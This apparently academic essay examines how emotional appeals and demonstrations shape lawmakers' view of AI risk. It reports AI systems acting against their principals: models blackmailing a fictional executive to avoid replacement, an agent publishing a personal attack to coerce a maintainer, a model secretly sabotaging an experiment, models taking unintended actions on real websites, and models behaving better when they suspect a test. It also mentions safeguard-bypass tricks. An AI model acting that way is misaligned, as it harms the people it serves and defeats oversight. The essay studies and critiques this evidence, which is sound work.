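Aristotle worried more about irrelevant appeals in courts than in political assemblies. He thought members of an assembly would guard against such appeals because they were deciding about their own vital interests, whereas jurors were deciding other people's affairs and might surrender to one side. A modern legislator who votes on AI rules is mostly in the juror's position.

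### Emotion as a step in an argument

In *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, Dow (2019) defends a similar view in his own right. He holds that persuasion should give people grounds that help justify the conclusion, but need not be dispassionate. His main example is Sojourner Truth's 1851 speech for women's rights, in which she said that she had ploughed, reaped and chopped as much as any man. Her listeners could come to admire women's contributions, and then feel indignant that women were treated so much worse than men. Their indignation could serve as a premise for concluding that they should stop opposing women's suffrage.

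Dow argues that an emotion can justify something only if it rests on good grounds and the person who feels it takes what it represents to be true. Someone who fears a dog they know to be harmless does not meet the second condition. Dow's other example is the prophet Jonah, who warned the people of Nineveh that destruction was coming. Their justification for changing their ways was only as good as their grounds for believing him. Dow also imagines Jonah showing them armies massing beyond the nearby hills, so that they rely on what they see instead of his word.

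He also warns that a rule against emotional speech would favour the dispassionate style of white, middle-class men over the styles of less privileged groups. A similar rule in a legislature would shut out most bereaved parents, who can hardly be expected to testify without emotion.

However, an emotion doesn't add to the evidence it rests on. Dow uses the philosopher Michael Brady's example of a bull with sharp horns advancing rapidly across a field. The horns and the speed are good reasons to think the bull is dangerous, but the fear they cause is not a further reason. Clarity doesn't make an emotion reliable either, since a jealous person may picture an imaginary affair in great detail. So the alarm that members of Congress reported after the NCITE session was no evidence about AI beyond what they had seen on the screen.

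Brady thinks emotions are valuable because they make people look for reasons. Dow replies that the legitimacy of an appeal would then depend on what the audience did afterwards, which the speaker can't control. Brady's idea still has some merit here, because if fear leads a staffer to check error rates, it has probably done some good. But an official who goes straight from a briefing to a vote has no time to check anything, so Dow's stricter requirement seems safer for briefings.

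### Emotion as insight and emotion as bias

Some philosophers claim that people need emotion to understand a risk fully. Roeser, in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, argues that feelings such as sympathy and indignation alert people to questions of fairness, justice and autonomy that a count of expected deaths omits. She starts from research by the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues, who found that laypeople and experts gave similar estimates of how many people various technologies killed each year. The two groups' judgments of how risky the technologies were differed significantly. Experts mostly meant expected deaths by "risk", but laypeople also cared about factors such as whether people had accepted the danger voluntarily and whether those who bore it also got the benefits. The researchers eventually listed 18 such considerations, many of which also appear in philosophers'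 work on the ethics of risk.

Roeser also cites patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio who had stopped feeling emotions after damage to a particular part of the brain. They did as well as before on intelligence tests and still knew that it was wrong to lie or steal. But they behaved badly in everyday situations, and in a gambling experiment they took risks that other people refused. This is good evidence that people need emotions to make practical decisions, but it does not show that any particular emotion is correct.

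*In Evaluating Technological Risks, When and Why Should We Consult Our Emotions?* (Nyholm, 2020) describes Arizona residents who threw rocks at experimental self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. One of Uber's test cars had killed a local person. A man told the New York Times, "I don't want to be their real-world mistake." Nobody could have answered him with the number of crashes per million miles, because part of his complaint was that he had never agreed to take part in the experiment. His anger was a response to a real moral issue, whether or not the attacks were justified.

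According to Hayenhjelm (2020), in *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?*, Roeser holds that moral emotions are necessary for moral knowledge but need checking because they can mislead. She considers fear and disgust the most likely to do so. She suggests correcting them partly with more emotion, since sympathy can help people see a risk from someone else's position and reconsider their first reaction. This remedy is less reassuring when people have misjudged a probability.

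The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of emotion in risk policy. He objects to it partly because people feeling a strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. In *Laws of Fear*, which Kahan, Slovic and colleagues review in *Fear of Democracy* (2005), he proposes giving more authority to experts who are insulated from politics. He also advises governments that want to calm fears of an unlikely danger to change the subject, because reassurance can make people more worried.

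In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that empathy, by which he means feeling what another person feels, is a poor moral guide. He compares it to a spotlight, which picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. One of his examples is a vaccine that makes a particular child gravely ill. People feel for that child and may want to stop the programme, but they can't empathise in the same way with the unknown children who would die without it. Bloom instead recommends compassion guided by reasoning about consequences, so his argument counts against relying on a single painful story more than against emotion in general.

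Kahan (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, contrasts two views of emotion. In the first, which he attributes to Sunstein and others, emotion is a quick and error-prone substitute for weighing costs and benefits. In the second, which Kahan prefers, emotion is a way of perceiving which attitude to a risk best expresses one's values. In his example of school shootings, people with egalitarian values focus on the dead children and become more worried about guns, while people with individualist or hierarchical values focus on staff whom the law had forbidden to bring guns to school and become more worried about gun control. A speaker who tells a true story therefore can't be sure which part of it listeners will focus on.

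Kahan and his colleagues compared the two conceptions in an experiment on nanotechnology. About 80 per cent of the participants had heard little or nothing about it, yet close to 90 per cent had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Emotion had more influence on participants who already knew something about nanotechnology, and on those who received information during the study. If emotion were a substitute for information, it should have had less influence on these people. Kahan concludes that people need information before their feelings can reflect what a technology means for their values, though he says that one study can't settle the matter. Another possible explanation is that better-informed people are better at finding facts to support what they already feel.

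Much of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Sunstein and Bloom have good reason to distrust strong feelings about whether a technology will kill many people, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. But whether it is acceptable to expose people to a danger without asking them is a moral question that counting deaths can't settle. In a later talk, Roeser (2019) argued that statistics should inform emotions so that people don't neglect probability, and that emotions should inform decisions so that people avoid what she calls "complexity neglect".

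Kahan's preferred conception is less useful as a standard for judging appeals, because an emotion can express a person's values and still misjudge a danger. A man's calm about a polluted river may express his faith in free markets, but the water will still make him ill. Kahan himself accepts that emotions can be right or wrong, and that people of every outlook share an interest in safety from disease and catastrophe.

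### Fit in object and in strength

Fear presents its object as dangerous, anger as a wrong, and pity as someone suffering undeservedly. An emotion fits in shape if its object really is that way, and it fits in size if the feeling is in proportion to the danger, wrong or suffering. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson use these terms in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000).

They also distinguish whether an emotion fits from whether it would be good to feel it. A joke can be funny even when it would be cruel to laugh. Similarly, a campaigner can't show that a senator's terror is fitting by pointing out that it will help pass a good law. Fit also differs from the justification Dow asks for. Someone who runs from a realistic toy gun has good grounds for fear, but the fear doesn't fit because there is no danger.

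Fear of a real danger can still be unfitting. Suppose a county election official in a darkened conference room hears an AI copy of her own voice telling voters that their polling station has moved. Someone could make such a call, so some fear is fitting. But if the county could correct the message within an hour and she concludes that the next election is lost, her fear is too strong. If the county's real weakness is instead that it has no quick way to reach voters, her fear has the wrong target when she blames one software company, since many tools can copy a voice. Some of her shock may also come from the dark room, the loudspeakers and her colleagues' gasps. She would have felt that part even if a comedian had imitated her as a joke, so it should not affect her decisions about elections.

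Calm can also fail to fit the facts. Aristotle observes that people at sea may feel confident because they have never met bad weather, or because experience has given them the means to deal with it. Only the experienced sailors' confidence fits the facts. An official who has never thought about cloned voices may be calm out of similar inexperience, and a frightening demonstration might bring her closer to the fear the danger warrants.

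### When true statements mislead

A hospital's report on a surgeon could open with the one patient who died and put her 2,000 successful operations in an appendix. Every statement might be true, and a careful reader would learn about both the death and the successes. But the death would come to mind first and would probably weigh too heavily when the hospital decided whether to renew her contract.

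Several philosophers have recently argued that there are standards for what people attend to as well as for what they believe. In *Prejudice as the Misattribution of Salience*, Jessie Munton argues that prejudice can consist entirely in how readily some information comes to mind, even if all of it is accurate. A shopkeeper might know the true rate of theft by teenagers and hold no false beliefs about them, but organise what he knows badly, so that he thinks of theft whenever a teenager comes in.

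In *Harmful Salience Perspectives* (2022), Ella Whiteley considers how attention can harm the people it is directed at. She suggests that some women who have been raped may avoid testifying in court because they don't want the rape to become the most noticeable thing about them. Its prominence could harm them even though the rape happened. A parent who tells a legislature how their child died similarly risks having the child remembered mainly for the death.

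Sebastian Watzl has called for an ethics of attention, an account of what people ought to attend to, when and why. Susanna Siegel's *Salience Principles for Democracy* (2022) addresses part of this question for journalism. She thinks journalists need principles for choosing and framing stories, because citizens can't govern themselves well if they never attend to the problems they share. The people who brief officials make similar choices for a much smaller audience, usually with no editor to check them.

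None of this work gives a formula for how prominent a fact should be. For an official, that depends on the decision. One way to judge a fact's weight is to ask how much the best choice would change if the fact were different. One patient's death would matter a great deal if the surgeon had performed only three operations, and very little if she had performed 2,000.

### A test with four conditions

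Accurate salience-setting means making a fact stand out about as much as it should count in the decision. The following test is a rule of thumb based on the ideas above, not an established standard. An appeal passes if it meets all four conditions.

1. Its content is true.
2. The case it presents is typical, or the speaker says clearly that it isn't.
3. The relevant numbers come with the image or story.
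4. The feeling it arouses would survive, at about the same strength, if the official learned the rest of the relevant facts.

The third condition needs some flexibility. When a complaint is about consent, as it partly was in Arizona, the relevant information may be who agreed to what. The fourth condition is about whether the feeling would still be warranted, not just whether it would persist, since people can go on fearing a dog they know to be harmless. A presenter who supplies the numbers but rushes through them after an upsetting video also fails this condition.

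The same true story can pass the test and then fail it. In an invented example, a state uses AI software to advise callers to a health line. Helen Marsh, aged 52, rang about an aching jaw, and the software told her to see a dentist. She died of a heart attack that night. The state has counted similar deaths over a year and estimated how many there would have been if nurses had taken the same calls.

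| Callers' main symptom | Calls | Deaths after wrong advice from software | Estimated deaths after wrong advice from nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw or back pain | 10,000 | 12 | 4 |
| Chest pain | 90,000 | 8 | 26 |
| Total | 100,000 | 20 | 30 |

The health committee first considers a bill that would send all callers with jaw or back pain to a nurse. Helen's sister tells the committee what happened to Helen. She adds that Helen was one of 12 who died among 10,000 such callers, and that probably only four would have died if nurses had taken the calls. The members are upset. Her appeal passes because nothing else in the table gives them reason to worry less about these callers, and the bill would reduce total deaths from 20 to 12.

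A second bill would ban the software from every call. The sister tells the same story in the same words, and says truthfully that 20 people died in a year after the software gave them wrong advice. She doesn't mention that 30 would have died if nurses had handled the calls. If the committee bans the software, ten more people will die each year. The appeal fails the third condition because it omits the comparison that matters most. It fails the fourth because the members would no longer be alarmed about the software as a whole if they knew that comparison. It arguably fails the second as well, since nine in ten of the calls covered by the ban are about chest pain, which the software handles better than nurses do.

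If the sister had never seen the estimate for nurses, she would not be a manipulator on Noggle's account, but the committee would still be misled. The test assesses how an appeal affects an official's picture of a risk, so a charge of manipulation usually needs further evidence about the speaker.

### Disagreement about the right weight

The health line has a year of records, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. People who have thought hard about AI disagree about whether it could kill everyone, as Crane and Atkinson's exchange at the April roundtable illustrated. A critic can therefore object that the test assumes an answer to the main question in dispute, since nobody can say whether an official's fear is too strong without knowing how much weight the danger deserves.

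This is a serious objection to the fourth condition, but it is much weaker against the others. A presenter who passes off the one useful answer in fifty as typical misleads the official whether the chance of catastrophe is one in ten or one in ten million. The disagreement is also one of the relevant facts, so a speaker who puts the chance at one in two should add that other informed people put it far lower. Whether the appeal meets the fourth condition then depends on whether the official's fear would persist after hearing that.

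The test can also rule out extremes. Suppose that serious estimates of a disaster's probability run from one in a thousand to one in ten. An appeal that leaves a minister certain that the disaster will happen, or certain that it won't, fails the test whichever estimate is right. Within that range, the test can't determine which of two honest speakers has the emphasis right.

Someone must also decide which estimates count as serious, and a campaigner and an industry lobbyist would probably choose differently. The test doesn't specify which estimates to choose, but it requires both of them to tell the official which ones they included, so an opponent can challenge the selection.

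## What a demonstration proves and what it only suggests

A legislator who watches an AI system do something dangerous no longer has to take anyone's word that it can. The demonstration may also lead the legislator to believe that the system does this often, or that people will soon get hurt, but those claims need separate evidence.

Suppose a locksmith picks a standard front-door lock in twenty seconds in front of a housing committee. The members now know that the lock can fail, but not how many people have the locksmith's skill or how many other locks would open as quickly. If most burglars break a window instead, a law requiring better locks would prevent few burglaries, however impressive the demonstration was.

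The expected number of harms from an AI system is roughly the product of three figures: how often a dangerous situation arises, how likely the system is to behave badly in it, and how likely the bad behaviour is to cause harm that would not have happened anyway. A demonstration usually gives evidence only about the second figure, and often shows only that it is above zero. If the situation arises once in a million uses, even a system that always misbehaves in it will do so only once in a million uses.

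Vividness makes it easy to forget the other two figures. The presenter shows the beginning of a disaster and describes the end, and nothing draws attention to the steps in between. Sunstein's point that strong emotion leads people to neglect probability applies here, including to the April 2026 House demonstration, where members watched plans appear but nobody had to carry them out.

### The White House test tubes

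In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a black box not much bigger than a Rubik's Cube to a White House meeting on biological risks. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that, assembled correctly, could have started a pandemic. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that an AI chatbot had given Casagrande the recipe. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times investigation, reports instead that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked ChatGPT for help and put the unassembled pieces into the tubes, which a colleague took to the meeting. In both accounts, the person questioning the chatbot was an expert who could judge its answers.

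The Times describes the chatbot's instructions as accurate, down to which raw materials to buy. The officials therefore learned that a public chatbot would correctly advise a specialist on this subject, and that the specialist could get the ingredients. The availability of the ingredients has at least as much to do with the companies that sell synthetic DNA as with AI, and it would be worrying even if chatbots did not exist.

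Nobody assembled the pathogen, so the tubes could not show that a real attacker would have succeeded. They also could not show how much the chatbot had helped, since much of the relevant information was already in scientific journals and online. Esvelt could also have noticed a wrong answer that an amateur might have followed.

Evidence on these gaps is mixed. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, compares making a virus to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together, which he doubts an amateur could do. Research, including a study backed by AI companies, has found that chatbots help novices learn some laboratory skills but don't help much with the full range of tasks needed to make a virus from scratch. However, ChatGPT outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in a test of difficult questions about laboratory work. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary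 Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put too much weight on the need for tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and struggle to write down. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, though making explosives is only indirect evidence about making viruses.

Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, told the Times that experienced people often have less trouble making a virus than turning it into a weapon, and that chatbots might help them with the planning. If he is right, the demonstration may have been a better model of a trained biologist with bad intentions than of the amateur many people imagine. Such biologists are presumably far rarer than amateurs, but each would be more dangerous.

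Nearly three years later, Times reporters reproduced the finding by using a standard trick for getting round safeguards, and ChatGPT discussed details of the same virus. In August 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician whom they accused of trying to extract a poison for an Islamic State attack. A lead investigator said the man had sought advice from ChatGPT and AI-powered Google searches. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, he had asked for information already available online. It is not known whether the advice helped him more than a library would have.

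The tubes were a fair and useful exhibit for a meeting about whether DNA companies should check their customers, but they were much weaker evidence about the chance of a pandemic. According to the Times, most experts still consider a major biological catastrophe unlikely, though it could kill millions of people.

### What CivAI's audiences could check for themselves

TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* (January 2026) describes a biological demonstration by the nonprofit CivAI. Co-founder Lucas Hansen showed the reporter an app that got AI models to produce what looked like step-by-step instructions for making dangerous pathogens. Clicking any step brought up a clearer explanation. CivAI had given about two dozen private showings to lawmakers' offices, national security officials and congressional committees.

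The reporter admitted to having no way of knowing whether the instructions would work, and most of the officials probably couldn't tell either. Siddharth Hiregowdara, the other founder, said that independent experts in biology and virology had found the steps "by and large correct." That is some evidence, but a mostly correct procedure can still fail at a single step. Anthropic had tested one of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in trials where independent experts assess how far a model could help a novice, and had concluded that it fell below the threshold for danger. Although Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, how much a model helps a novice is closer to what a legislator needs to know than whether its text is correct.

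The models on Hansen's laptop were already old, and the companies had since tightened their safeguards, which complicates CivAI's best story. Hiregowdara recalled that the app shocked senior congressional staff because lobbyists for a major AI company had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented such behaviour. If the lobbyists meant every publicly available model, one counterexample refuted them and the staff were right to be shocked, but if they meant only the newest models, a demonstration on older ones did not contradict them.

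But a company can't dismiss the demonstration just because the models were old, since older versions often remain available. When the Times asked Claude about a microbe that attacks crops, it refused and suggested switching to a previous version, which gave a detailed answer. Anthropic said it offers the switch deliberately because older models are less likely to provide harmful information.

CivAI's personalised simulations for state lawmakers require much less trust. Josh Lowenthal, a member of the California Assembly, let CivAI use his likeness in one and told Pluribus News that the clones of his voice and image were "strikingly accurate." Anyone who knows him can judge that by listening. CivAI used publicly available tools and personal details like those on a LinkedIn profile, so an ordinary fraudster could do the same. The fraudster could then misuse a convincing clone without any laboratory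 work.

Another simulation produced fake news stories about polling stations closing because of threats. It showed that such stories are easy to make, but not how many voters would believe one or how quickly election officials could correct it. Real cases can provide some of that evidence. In the same week as the Pluribus News report, former Argentine president Mauricio Macri said a deepfake of him commenting on local elections in Buenos Aires was attempted electoral fraud.

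Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, showed CivAI's material to election officials from the state's 15 counties. "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you," he said. Such a deepfake may well get an official's attention, and using one seems fair if the official consents. But an official who hears a copy of their own voice learns nothing more about how common voice fraud is.

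CivAI calls its evidence "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand." This is nearly true of the voice clones, but a user of the biological app can confirm firsthand only that some text appeared.

CivAI's founders say they don't pitch particular policies to lawmakers. CivAI also wants AI developers held responsible for the harm they cause others, which is a broad political aim. An official who hears both statements can take that aim into account, and CivAI then avoids the charge of hiding it.

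### Anthropic's blackmail test

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had blackmailed a supervisor in a fictional test. It then published a fuller study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that could read and send a company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace Alex with another system that day, and that he was having an affair. In the main version, Alex also had instructions to serve American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. The instructions never mentioned blackmail. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model and counted how often the model used the affair to try to stop the replacement.

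| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% | 0% |

By the usual statistical formula, 96 cases in 100 runs put Claude Opus 4's true rate for that prompt between about 90 and 98 per cent. But all 100 runs used the same prompt, so they don't show how the model would behave under a different one. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80 per cent to about zero when the researchers removed the conflict of goals.

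The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also closed off the peaceful options with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the rest of the board could not be reached, and that any successor would agree with him. Anthropic acknowledged that real workplaces usually offer more choices. It also warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model may use the affair because its inclusion in the scenario suggests it is meant to be used. At the time, Anthropic knew of no cases of this misbehavior in real use.

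News coverage left out much of this. Fortune's headline on 23 May 2025, *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025), didn't indicate that the engineer was fictional, although the summary below it did. Semafor's headline the same day, *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), included the condition in two words. A legislator who saw only the Fortune headline could reasonably have concluded that a real person had been threatened.

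The following March, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted an unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment team, who had told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people." The published study's stated aims are early warning and help with developing safeguards. Both accounts may be true, and one team member may not speak for the rest.

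The remark is a reason to ask about the scenarios that the team tried and dropped, because when researchers search for a striking result, the one they publish will be more striking than most of what they saw. It doesn't change any figure in the table, and Anthropic released its code so that others could check the figures. It also doesn't prove manipulation, which on Noggle's 1996 account depends on whether the team thought the worry it aimed to cause was warranted. Klenk would ask whether the team chose blackmail because it would teach officials something or only because officials would remember it.

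The results also went out of date quickly. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the earlier behaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with hardly any practice using tools such as email. They think that, without relevant training, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI systems do in fiction. Anthropic researchers reduced the misbehaviour by training models on stories about AI systems that behave well, and on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma.

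Kutasov and colleagues also caution against trusting a good score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios similar to the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. An AI company that shows a committee this score is also giving a demonstration, which proves only that the model behaves well in that test.

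### Talking apes and existence proofs

The strongest methodological criticism came from inside government, in a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines research on AI "scheming," the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want the system to have. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers recorded such feats without asking how often they would occur by chance. The excitement ended when the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

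Summerfield and colleagues find the same reliance on anecdote in AI research. In one often-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't. Leaving out those facts makes a supervised exercise sound like a machine acting on its own initiative.

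They also object that many studies lack a proper comparison. Some researchers give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish its task no matter what and to shut down, and then report any wavering as resistance to shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way, but nobody would treat that as a reason to warn a minister. They argue that the cover story in such studies often causes more of the alarm than the model's behaviour does.

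This objection applies only in part to the blackmail test, which had a control. None of the models blackmailed anyone when there was no threat and no conflict of goals, so the threat and the conflict caused the behaviour. But removing them also removes the plot, so the control can't distinguish a model that was protecting itself from one that was continuing a thriller. Later findings by Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the thriller plot explains a good deal of the behaviour.

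The third complaint is about human-like language. Anthropic described models as "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions." Summerfield and colleagues reply that a good actor can play a gangster without being inclined to hurt anyone offstage, and that models can take on many roles. Words like "willing" make a pattern of outputs sound like the behavior of a character with motives, and officials can easily assume that a character will behave the same way everywhere.

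The Next Web replies that Kyle would receive the same letter whether or not the model was role-playing. That is right about the damage a letter could do, but predicting how often such letters will arrive requires knowing what makes the model write them. If it writes them because the scene reads like fiction, they may be rare in ordinary offices.

Researchers sometimes defend a single striking case as an existence proof. In one experiment, a model managing a fictional share portfolio traded on inside information and then hid this from its manager. The researchers said they were not estimating how likely this was in practice. One case is enough to show that a model can behave this way, and to refute a company that says its safety training always prevents such behaviour. Anthropic similarly concluded from its own test that current training did not reliably prevent blackmail.

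Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases, but they argue that without repetition nobody can tell a tendency from an accident. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have made one mistake. The blackmail test was run 100 times, which largely resolves this worry within the scenario, but not beyond it.

Another difficulty is that an existence proof works only if the case is what the presenter says it is. If the model was only following the cues of a story, the test proves that it can write a blackmail letter when a story calls for one, which few people doubted. If it would do the same in a real office with the same facts, the test proves something much more important. The dispute over the blackmail test is mostly about which of these it showed.

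Summerfield and colleagues argue that the importance of an outcome doesn't make the evidence for it any better. They therefore reject some people's view that any evidence of scheming should count when the possible harm is enormous. An official can still act on weak evidence when the stakes are high, while continuing to call it weak. A presenter who makes the evidence sound stronger than it is prevents the official from deciding whether weak evidence is enough to act on.

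They concede that their analogy fails in one respect, because chimpanzees, unlike AI models, were not getting more capable every few months. If researchers wait to run every possible control, they could end up publishing a finding about a model that nobody uses any more. Early release is therefore sometimes justified, but the model's date and version are then part of the result.

### When the display is fiction, or a threat

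A film can depict a danger without demonstrating a working system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the short film *Slaughterbots* with the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, and it was first shown in November 2017 at UN arms talks in Geneva. In it, palm-sized drones recognise people by their faces and kill them with small explosive charges. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the film shows the result of combining and shrinking technologies that already exist.

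Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, objected in the magazine IEEE Spectrum the next month. He agreed that the basic components were real and that terrorists might build crude versions. But he argued that the massacres in the film depended on governments mass-producing the drones, nobody having an effective defence, and terrorists obtaining and launching them in huge numbers. Russell and three colleagues replied in the same magazine that mass production was likely unless a treaty prevented it, and that relying on defences to protect civilians would be unwise.

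Both sides accepted that such a drone was possible. They disagreed about production, defence and access, and the film could not provide evidence on any of these, because a director can make a defence fail as easily as succeed. A treaty meant to prevent massacres has to be negotiated before one happens, so it is reasonable to show diplomats an imagined case. The problem is Russell's closing statement, which is true of the drone's components but comes straight after the massacres and makes them seem somewhat more credible.

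A harder case is a proposal by a contributor to an AI safety forum for demonstrations that would clearly be capable of threatening particular world leaders, from several countries at once, in a way that each of them would feel viscerally. The contributor says the organisers should stay out of jail, and likens this to the difference between a really good prank and actually hurting someone. The contributor also wants the system to depend as little as possible on general intelligence, and to have just enough independence for that independence to be frightening.

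This argument has some merit, since a leader who feels personally safe from AI may be wrong, and companies routinely pay security testers to break into their buildings and networks. But those testers have permission, as CivAI had from Lowenthal. Without permission, a display whose message is "we could reach you" would be hard to distinguish from intimidation, whatever the organisers intended. It would also pressure the leader through fear for their own life, when the decision concerns everyone else's lives.

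The preference for a narrow system creates a separate problem, because leaders would see something close to a weapon, while the organisers presumably worry most about a far more general AI that people can't control. Under Gorin's account, the briefer who showed the terrorism clip was wrong because of the same mismatch. If the leaders had agreed to take part, and the organisers explained how the system differed from the one they feared, most of these objections would no longer apply, but the demonstration would also lose much of the shock it is meant to produce.

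Other people in these forum debates doubt that any demonstration would persuade every sceptic. Someone who believes that no institution would be foolish enough to deploy a dangerous system learns nothing from watching one misbehave in a laboratory. Evidence of how companies and governments have behaved would be more relevant, because that person's disagreement is about institutions.

### Real incidents and models that suspect a test

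By 2026 advocates could cite a real incident instead of relying on fictional office scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected code from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This was an attempt at coercion, though not blackmail over an affair, and nobody had written a scenario to produce it.

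In September Anthropic reported possible misuse of Claude for biological weapons work and noted that no company had yet made such evidence public (Zimmermann, 2026, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*). The report covered five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported such weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Because the users were scientists, the cases fit Kuhn's concern about experienced people better than the common picture of a novice with a chatbot.

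In October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Legislators have already started to use such evidence. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, cited cases in which models from Anthropic and Meta got into external systems during testing in arguing that the government needs planned emergency powers over AI.

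These incidents prove that some of the behaviour happens outside invented scenarios. They don't show how often it happens, which would require knowing how many times models had the same opportunity and did nothing wrong. Several happened while companies were testing their models, so the websites were real but the models were not in ordinary use. A presenter who calls them "real-world incidents" should explain which part was real.

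Tests have become harder to interpret because models often write that they may be in one. In 2025, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide whether the blackmail scenario was a test or real before acting. The model labelled it a test in 64.8 per cent of 500 runs and real in 21.4 per cent, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 6.5 per cent of the runs it labelled a test and 55.1 per cent of those it labelled real. If these labels reflect how the model actually treats a situation, which Anthropic says is uncertain, tests may make models look safer than they are.

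The pattern is not always so clear. Lynch and colleagues put several newer models in a fictional AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model was likely to object to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the other 8, but these samples are too small to tell whether suspicion made any difference. When researchers in a separate study suppressed the internal signals by which Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to register that it was being tested, its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 per cent.

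A frightening result may therefore overstate the danger in real use because the model is acting out an obvious test scenario, and a reassuring one may understate it because the model behaves better when it detects a test. Lynch and colleagues caution that they deliberately searched for failures, that their scenarios often suit the models they were developed on, and that 20 runs are too few to rank models. A model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still misbehave up to about 16 per cent of the time.

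### What a fair demonstration discloses

Summerfield and colleagues recommend that researchers who report a striking example also report how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances. Officials need this information at least as much as scientists do, because they usually can't look it up in an appendix. They also need to know what danger the demonstration shows beyond those that already exist and why someone is showing it to them, and a fair presenter would disclose all of this.

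1. **Set-up.** This means the model and its version, the instructions and tools it had, any safeguards the presenter removed, and any harmless options the scenario ruled out. CivAI's audiences, for example, needed to know that the biological app ran on older models.
2. **Number of attempts.** The count should include earlier versions of the scenario that the presenter tried and abandoned. One success in 50 tries suggests a true rate somewhere between about 0.4 and 10 per cent, while one success with no count suggests almost nothing about the rate.
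3. **Failures.** The official should hear how often the model refused, gave a wrong answer or behaved well, and who checked the answers that looked right.
4. **Comparison with existing means.** For misuse, the question is what the same person could do with a search engine, a textbook or a willing accomplice. For a model's own misconduct, it might be how often a human employee with the same access does the same thing.
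5. **Purpose.** The presenter should say who paid for the demonstration, what they hope the official will do, and whether they chose the example because it was typical or because it was memorable.

A presenter could explain the blackmail test in less than a minute. They could say that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 96 of 100 runs, in a scenario that researchers had revised to make blackmail more likely and that left no peaceful way out. Four of the 16 models tested did so in 15 runs or fewer, and no model did so without a threat or a conflict of goals. Later Claude models score zero, although they may recognise the test. The presenter would add that at least one member of the research team wanted a result that policymakers would remember.

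Some details can't be made public. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested a chatbot for its maker and was so shaken by its plan for a biological attack that he went for a walk to clear his head. A confidentiality agreement stops him from naming the product, and he and the Times withheld details that might help an attacker. In such cases the presenter can still disclose the number of attempts and the purpose, and let an independent expert with the right clearance examine the rest. An official who has only the presenter's word for the hidden part should give it about as much weight as any other unchecked testimony.

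## When victims' stories inform lawmakers and when they mislead them

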